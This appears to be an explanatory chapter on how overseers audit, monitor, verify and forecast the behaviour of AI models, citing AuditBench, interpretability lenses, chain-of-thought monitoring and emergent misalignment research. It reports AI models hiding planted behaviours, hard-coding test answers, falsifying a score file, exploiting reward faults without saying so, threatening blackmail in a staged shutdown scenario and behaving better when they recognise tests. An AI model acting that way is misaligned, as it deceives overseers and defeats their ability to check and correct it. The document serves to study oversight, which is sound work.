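Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a task companies already need done, recognising harmful intent in users' requests. They wanted a detector that would still work on kinds of request missing from its training examples. Linear probes performed better and took little compute. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar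 view in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for finding poor-quality data and misleading correlations, but simple methods achieved similar results. The researchers did not rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

These comparisons favour the probe in one respect, because its maker supplies examples of what it should detect. A sparse autoencoder should be most useful when an overseer doesn't know what to look for. The results are therefore evidence against using it to detect known problems, but weaker evidence about its value in an open-ended audit.

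Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and worked on the modular addition network, described a broader shift in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). His team moved away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards methods it can test on today's models, using tasks connected to a concrete safety goal. Barez and colleagues count this pragmatic approach as one of six in the field. Another, which they call ambitious interpretability, still aims to explain a model's mechanisms completely.

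### AuditBench

Testing on one planted objective can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, which produced four versions of each. Before this last step, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts. The stronger method reduced that to about 2 per cent.

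The investigator was also an AI, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the model under investigation, either with no other tool or with one of 12 additional tools, making 13 configurations. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

Black-box tools work only with a model's inputs and outputs. Prefilling, for example, forces a model to begin its reply with words the investigator chooses. White-box tools read or change the activations. They include sparse autoencoders and steering, which adds a direction to the activations to push the model's replies towards, say, honesty. The best results came from black-box tools with a helper, a second model that wrote a varied batch of prompts so that the agent didn't have to:

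| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools did help on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. No tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. A real auditor would not know which group a new model most resembled.

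Success also depended on whether the agent could use a tool's output. One model cheated by writing programs with the expected test answers built in. The sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can produce good evidence when researchers test it alone and still not help an investigator. They give several causes. Agents often neglected a tool, and they never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these confessions. Checking whether evidence fits a known answer is also much easier than thinking of the answer.

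In a few cases a white-box tool made a large difference. One group of models criticised proposals to regulate AI. On the easiest version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 15 runs when it used prefilling with a helper.

A more capable investigator might learn more with the same tools, and the researchers expect the gap may narrow. The benchmark could also overstate how well the tools work, since narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than an aim that emerged gradually over a model's whole training. AuditBench is therefore reasonable evidence about which tools are worth having, but a success rate of 58 per cent shouldn't reassure anyone about a model that passes an audit.

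### Reading the words a model might say

Anthropic's researchers published a different method in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from the fact that a small change in a network's activations at one layer will change what the model is likely to say, both immediately and later in the text. The researchers calculated these effects across a thousand texts and averaged them into one matrix, J, for each layer. They called the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a matrix of effects. To read the activations h at that layer, they compute

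word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model produce at some point, even if those words never appear in the current text.

One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared on the list at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that the list had recorded a step the model used. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), these patterns cover only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal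 activity. Without them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The researchers compare these patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain.

The most useful examples for an overseer come from audits. While Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the model edited a score file to make a system's performance look better than it was. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared on the list. In a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, "fake" and "secretly" appeared on the list at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests, but they did not appear in an unmodified model.

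The lens also raised a doubt about one of Anthropic's own tests, a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did, but "fake" and "fictional" were on the lens's list before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its earlier restraint may have depended partly on signs that the scenario was a test, which an overseer would not have learned from its behavior alone.

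These are case studies, so they don't establish how often the lens would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. The lens reads only concepts with single-word names, and it doesn't show how the words on the list relate to one another. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Well-practised skills also seem to bypass the workspace. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the wrong language but still continued a Spanish passage in Spanish. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might be just as invisible, and the researchers decline to claim that monitoring the workspace would be enough.

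### A formal guarantee, one layer at a time

An overseer who reads features relies on a sparse autoencoder or transcoder as a stand-in for the model, and assumes that the two closely match. Researchers usually check the match on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff ask whether anyone can prove it for a whole range of inputs, including those where the match is worst.

Let g(h) be what the stand-in should produce for activations h, and r(h) what it does produce. For a sparse autoencoder, g(h) is simply h. Their method tries to certify that, for a chosen number δ,

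|g(h) − r(h)| ≤ δ

for every number in the output and every h in a "box". A box is a region in which each activation can vary independently within a fixed range. Their Proposition 1 states that the method is sound: if it certifies δ, the inequality holds at every point in the box, including the infinitely many that nobody tested. The proposition also limits the computing time and memory the method needs. A computer proof checker verified the steps they added to an existing verification method.

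The guarantee requires the weights of both the layer and its stand-in. The verifier checks one layer at a time and must be given the box of possible inputs to that layer. Ladner and Althoff built the box from the activations that rewordings of a sentence produced at that layer, because carrying a set of possible inputs through all the earlier layers gives bounds too loose to be useful. The method is incomplete, so a failure to certify δ does not prove that the gap is larger. Exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

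Most of the main results concern GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, the method certified a δ below 1. This is not a small gap, since rewording a sentence shifted the model's own activations by similar amounts. The gap grew in later layers. The growth was at least partly real and not just the result of a looser proof, because the researchers also found particular activations there at which the mismatch was larger. Retraining a sparse autoencoder with verification in mind shrank the certified gap by about 90 per cent.

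A second calculation gives the minimum number of the 20 most active features that must stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Even after retraining, only two or three were guaranteed to stay. In separate experiments on five families of small models, the researchers compared the top 20 before and after a rewording. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either, so identical lists score 1. Replacing one word with a synonym could lower the score in the worst layer to 0.27 for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder and 0.62 for that of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

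The paper's title suggests a more pessimistic conclusion than its theorem supports. The theorem doesn't prove that interpretability is impossible, or even that unstable features are wrong. GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction for 21 per cent of the single-word replacements, so some of the instability in the features may accurately reflect instability in the model. The box also contains blends of activations that perhaps no actual sentence produces, and the worst case could be one of those.

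It also gives no guarantee for a whole model. That would require each layer's possible outputs to fit inside the next layer's box, and the boxes are still too small, by a factor of five in one example from GPT-2. A stand-in that matches closely could also still lack a feature for the thing an overseer is worried about. Ladner and Althoff consider the remaining work feasible. For now, overseers can get proofs for parts of small models.

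### The chain of thought

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An overseer can read this text without special tools. Researchers call it faithful if it states what actually influenced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to tell how the model is behaving or will behave. A chain of thought can leave out a good deal and still be monitorable.

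The design of language models gives us reason to expect the text to be informative. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do for each word. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group of more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, base their case for reading these texts on this limit. They argue that some harmful plans would be hard enough to require written reasoning, and that models often write their intentions down even when they don't need to.

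Easy steps leave no such trace. In one of the workspace experiments, Anthropic asked a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens listed "nine" and then "seven", but the model wrote only the sentence. A model's description of its method can also be plausible and wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it said it added numbers by the schoolbook method.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek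 R1's did 39 per cent of the time. In another experiment, models learned in training to exploit faults in the scoring. They exploited the faults on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most of the test environments their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning is a promising way to notice bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

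A hint that gives away the answer takes no reasoning to use, so this was a severe test. Later in 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a model needed substantial reasoning to use the hint, its chain of thought nearly always showed that it had used it. Both results make sense if written reasoning usually shows long calculations but often misses quick influences. Reading it would then help an overseer detect an elaborate plan much more than a simple bias, such as the hiring program's preference against people with career breaks.

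A broader study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025), used 13 evaluations in 24 environments to test how well another AI system could detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning. Reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than reading only the actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, did not noticeably reduce monitorability at the scale then in use. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could sometimes match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computing power.

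Korbak and colleagues had warned that this access was fragile. If training rewards only the final result, the reasoning may not stay in plain language. If developers reward reasoning that looks acceptable, the text may improve without the behaviour improving. Future models might also do long calculations entirely in their activations, without producing any text. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train a model further or release it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become less monitorable.

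## Can anyone foresee what a more capable system will do?

An overseer who can't understand a system's inner workings may still be able to predict its behavior, as a shepherd predicts a dog's. Prediction is harder when the system is better than its overseer at the task, and some researchers say they have proved that it is impossible in such cases.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person exists. If the proof works, the unforeseen strategies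 that Wiener warned about are certain to occur.

Even taken at face value, the proof shows only that no person can predict every decision a more capable system makes. Some decisions may still be easy to predict. When a chess engine has only one legal move, for example, even a beginner can predict it. An overseer mainly needs to predict the dangerous decisions, and the proof doesn't establish whether those are hard to predict.

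It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be equally smart. A developer who holds a model's weights can run a second copy on the same input, with the same random numbers, and see its answer before the original acts, even if she could not work out the answer herself. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that the copy did the predicting, but real overseers can use such copies. A more practical problem is that an agent's tenth action depends on how websites and people responded to the first nine, so the copy will soon diverge from the original unless somebody can simulate those responses.

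Yampolskiy's own examples show what remains predictable. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which moves it would choose, but they could predict that it would try to win. Anyone can forecast that a strong engine will beat an amateur, although a person who could forecast all its moves would play as well as it does. Yampolskiy quotes the online encyclopedia Arbital, which uses the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for how people become less confident about a program's exact actions and more confident about their final outcome as the program gets more intelligent. People can also predict some limits. No system, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Yampolskiy accepts all this, and says that his result doesn't exclude statistical forecasts that do better than chance.

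The chess forecast works because everyone knows the engine's goal. If Samuel had made his program play give-away checkers, a spectator who assumed it was playing to win would have been confidently wrong. Overseers of a trained model are closer to that spectator's position, since nobody wrote down the model's aims and auditors often fail to find them. Chess also has few legal moves at each turn. In a richer setting, a system might succeed by a method that its overseers wouldn't recognise as promising even if they saw it beforehand. Arbital's example is that people in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, although both were equally human.

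Nobody can predict a chess engine's moves, but it is perfectly safe because all it can do is move pieces. Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible therefore doesn't follow from unpredictability.

### Rice's theorem

A more rigorous argument comes from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result, now called Rice's theorem. It covers any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text is written, that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

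The proof turns any such checker into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints "yes". To find out whether program T stops on input I, write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, and discard anything it prints.
2. Print "yes".

The new program prints "yes" if T stops on I, and otherwise never reaches the second step. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore settle whether T stops, which Turing proved that no program can do in every case. For a different property, replace the second step with any program that has it. (This assumes that a program which runs for ever and prints nothing lacks the property. If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite one.)

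In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues conclude that nobody can compute whether to let a superintelligence run. They define containment as a control program that lets an AI run if it will not harm people and disables it if it will. The control program must therefore check for harm, and a check that worked for every program and input would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Their proof uses a program that runs another program and then harms humans, so it reaches the harmful step only if the other program halts. They apply this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it could simulate any other program and would take the state of the world as its input.

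Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reach the same result with an argument closer to Turing's original proof. Suppose a program could judge whether any AI is aligned. An adversary could build an AI that runs a copy of that program on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned", so the verdict would be wrong either way.

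Both proofs are about a checker that must be right about every possible program. They don't identify any particular AI whose safety is unknowable. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and people don't usually conclude that its behavior is completely unknowable.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", the simple programs that write the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of the same size. No general method can identify them. For programs with five internal states, the record holder since 1989 stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 possible rivals remained when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that the record holder was a busy beaver. People can therefore settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, but this one took 35 years, and the program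 was far smaller than any that an overseer of AI would have to check.

### Choosing a system that people can check

Designers can build their systems so that verification is possible, according to Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who wants mathematical proofs of safety. In a comment on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he wrote that people often cite the halting problem as a reason why nobody can verify software in general, but designers don't have to accept an arbitrary program. Even Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. He is pessimistic about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

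Melo and colleagues show how well this reply holds for neural networks. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so in principle someone could test all 2ᴸ possible inputs that are L bits long. That makes the question decidable, but this is of little practical use, because an input of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values. An agent is harder to check because it calls a model repeatedly until some condition is met, which may never happen. A cap on the number of steps guarantees that it stops.

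They also describe a less demanding approach, in which a judge program checks each of the network's answers as it appears. If an answer fails the check, the system gives a harmless stock answer instead. The system's output therefore always passes the check, whatever the network's weights are. The hard part is writing a judge program that can detect harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the argument for restricted programs. They noted that engineers already prove things about limited kinds of software, such as train scheduling systems, but thought that a superintelligence restricted in this way could not solve the problems people most want it to solve, like epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but no theorem establishes this, and it remains a practical judgement about what useful systems need.

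### Guarantees about a model of the world

The most developed proposal for choosing a checkable system is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). They think testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI. They point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent a decade.

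The proposal has three components. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't. Suppose an AI controls the valves of a chemical tank. The specification might be that the pressure stays below a limit, and the world model would describe how pressure responds to each valve. The verifier would check every setting the AI proposed, and a simple backup controller would take over whenever a setting failed the check. Nobody would need to understand the AI's weights or predict which safe setting it would choose.

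Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. That may be feasible for a tank, but another proposal he criticises would require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for people, and biologists don't know what much of the human genome does. A reply to Omohundro under Dickson's essay raises the same difficulty for software. A programmer might prove that a program never moves two motors in opposite directions, but to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in another person's database, she would need a description of every database it might contact, including the bugs.

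Defenders of the proposal answer that a world model can be true without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If this is true, a proof can rely on it without anyone knowing the actual temperature. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to the backup controller when they differ. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down.

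They also give a formula for what an imperfect model costs. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will in fact be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives at least 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. Such guarantees are therefore most convincing for short periods and well-understood machinery. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. But the AI's ability to predict the world doesn't give its overseers a model they can read and check.

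Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a £59 million programme based on these ideas, with David Dalrymple as its first director. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for the programme because ordinary models would probably acquire many of the same abilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme later dropped its next round of funding for physical applications and turned mainly to cybersecurity. The programme had also considered that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market, but ARIA now says that events have disproved this.

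### Trends in capability

Despite Dalrymple's surprise, progress has been fairly steady on one broad measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the average of 14 that Epoch reports since September 2024. Someone who had extended a straight line through the earlier scores would have predicted the September 2026 score to within a few points.

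An overseer can't learn much from an index score about what a model can do in practice, though. METR's "time horizon" is easier to interpret. It measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. But METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June it produced three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider the figures robust. Overseers can use the smooth trend in index scores to estimate roughly how much more capable the next model will be on average, but the time horizon, which is closer to what they need to know, has become too uncertain to use for the most capable models.

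No one could have predicted from either number that agents in a security test in July 2026 would break into a real company's systems. Overseers need forecasts of behaviour to foresee such events, and those forecasts have a more mixed record.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published a result they had not set out to find. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they took well-behaved language models and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a narrow set of examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with code that contained security holes. As expected, the models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This emergent misalignment was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

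Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code in an educational setting. Neither made the models misbehave more widely. The change must therefore have depended on both the security holes and the context in which the assistant supplied them. A developer who read the training data would have seen only faulty code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) says that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident.

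Later researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it robust across model families, model sizes and fine-tuning methods. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared after a model had almost finished learning the coding task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. When they trained models on medical examples instead, the link with size was even stronger (a correlation of 0.90), and early stopping prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67 per cent of cases.

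Some of the measurements may also reflect incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a handful of good examples realigned a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the two sets of examples. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could be misaligned, realigned and misaligned again. If something as trivial as answer length can change the result, a developer will struggle to predict the effect of a new dataset by looking at it.

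Researchers still dispute why such narrow training has such broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* argues that this is ordinary generalisation from the data, which researchers have made mysterious by describing models in human terms. There is some evidence that the effects are predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used models' activations on a set of test questions, recorded before any fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned the answers to different questions would be afterwards. They also tried various training schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. This makes it seem less likely than Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that stopping training early can preserve alignment without weakening performance on the narrow task.

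Within about a year of discovering this effect, researchers had tests for it, a partial remedy and some ability to predict it, which is fairly encouraging about known dangers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark that measures changes in eight kinds of bad behaviour and compares each harmful training set with a similar harmless one. But Zhang and colleagues could make their predictions only because they already knew which questions to ask. Before 2025, a developer with the same activations would have had no particular reason to test a coding model on questions unrelated to code.

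### Forecasting rare behaviour

Even when developers know what behaviour to look for, it may be too rare to appear in their tests. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000. A test with 1,000 requests has a 99 per cent chance of producing no dangerous answers. If the public sends a million requests, at least one dangerous answer is almost certain.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information out of a small test. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a request that it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. They therefore estimate each request's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it produces the behaviour in question. Then they look at how the highest p in the sample grows as the number of requests grows. They convert p into a score,

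ψ = −log(−log p)

and, drawing on the statistics of extreme values, assume that the top score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release.

Every tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴, so that −log p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000, and the worst request in 100,000 would succeed about one time in 60. A tester who only counted failures among the first 1,000 requests would probably have reported none.

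Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using two Claude models and versions of both from before their later training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), which suggests that some of the misses were very large. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and only 34 per cent were too low, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

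This method can predict events that haven't happened yet and requires no understanding of the weights, but it has clear limits. Someone must name the behaviour beforehand. The line is based on only ten data points, so an unlucky sample can tilt it. The misuse experiments assume that attackers don't adapt to the model's refusals, and the whole method assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test.

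A forecast of how often something will happen also doesn't show what it will look like. Developers want realistic examples of rare failures so they can prepare for them. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for generating these examples, using behaviours such as profanity and switching between languages. No training method from earlier work beat the simple baseline of sampling the model until enough real examples turn up and then fine-tuning it to produce more. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers, this baseline requires sampling about a million answers to get each real example.

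### Models that recognise a test

A forecast based on tests is unreliable if the model behaves differently when tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 refrained from blackmail in Anthropic's staged scenario.

A little arithmetic shows why it is so damaging. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of real situations. It recognises a fraction q of tests, whatever they are about, and always behaves well in those. The tests will then show a misbehaviour rate of

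(1 − q)p

If a model would behave dangerously 1 per cent of the time, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves safely in those, developers will measure a rate of 0.1 per cent and underestimate the danger tenfold. If it recognises every test, they will measure zero. Running more tests reduces errors due to small samples, but not this one. Jones and colleagues' method can't correct it either, because the method fits a line to probabilities that the model's awareness of being tested would also lower.

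The problem is probably worst for the behaviour people worry about most. Testers can easily copy ordinary coding requests from real use. But chances to blackmail an executive or seize control of a server are rare, so testers have to invent them, and invented situations tend to look artificial. In that case, q is highest in the tests where a low reading would be most reassuring.

A model could behave differently in tests without plotting against its testers. It could have learned from its training data that people treat obvious fiction differently from real life. Dalrymple and colleagues are concerned about a more sinister possibility, a system that looks for signs of a test in order to pass it and then acts differently after release. They consider this hard to rule out by experiment, since every experiment assumes that test conditions are enough like real ones. An overseer who sees only good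 behaviour in tests can't tell a safe model from either of these two kinds.

Developers can reduce q by building tests from real requests, or by suppressing the activations associated with tests, as Anthropic's researchers did. They can also release a model to a small number of users first and measure what it does in real situations. Jones and colleagues mention such beta tests as a partial answer to the mismatch between testing and use, though people's requests change over time. With a limited release, overseers learn about harmful behaviour only after it has affected someone, and they still won't know how the model would respond to an opportunity none of those users gave it.

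## Can a weaker overseer check work it could not have done?

An overseer who can't foresee what a system will do can still inspect its work before anyone relies on it, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a finished grid takes a minute or two to check. The checker only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9, and that the digits printed at the start are still in place. She doesn't need to know how the solver found the answer, and she would reach the same verdict if the solver were cleverer than she is or wanted to trick her.

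Mathematicians can get nearly the same security for some proofs. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Many are written in Lean, a programming language designed for them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of formal code in 11 days. No person could read all of that carefully, but a computer can check it, and experts concluded that the translation worked.

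### Seven hundred manuscripts

In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, mostly produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results, which came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model.

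About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's repository, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. OpenAI said some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It said its own audit had found the problems, but a later Infobae report, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

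Results without Lean proofs still need expert review, and there are few experts for so many papers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found one with a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

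Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The request makes good statistical sense. Suppose the model wrote a plausible but faulty proof for each of the 3,600 or so problems missing from the release. A reviewer who wrongly accepted only 2 per cent of these proofs would let through about 70 false results. The more attempts a system makes, the more likely some of its mistakes are to get past the reviewer, even if the system never tries to deceive anyone.

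A Lean proof removes that risk for the argument, but a person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. For example, in Lean's arithmetic for whole numbers from 0 upwards, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a statement that looks familiar may mean something slightly different. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026), four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

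That is still much less work than checking the proofs. One of the most striking manuscripts is a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spread out. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard mathematical library. An expert can check those nine lines and leave the rest to a computer, which is close to the best case for a weaker overseer.

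### Work without a proof checker

Most of the tasks people give to agents are hard to check automatically. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up its customer records by merging duplicates and deleting what is out of date. A program can confirm that the database still opens and that no two entries have the same email address, but it can't detect whether the agent merged the records of a father and son who share a name, or deleted a record that a lawyer will need next year. To automate that check, somebody would have to write down exactly what the company wants from its records, and the database may not contain the facts needed to apply those rules.

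Programmers can run tests on an agent's code, but tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. One of the AuditBench models passed tests by building the expected answers into its programs. Some work is harder to check than to do. Changing a single line can put a security hole into a large program, but ruling out such a change requires understanding the whole program.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a system that is better at the task. These methods are hard to test because someone has to know the right answers to tell whether the overseer was fooled. Nearly all the experiments therefore use questions whose answers the experimenters know and the overseer doesn't.

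### A person and an assistant

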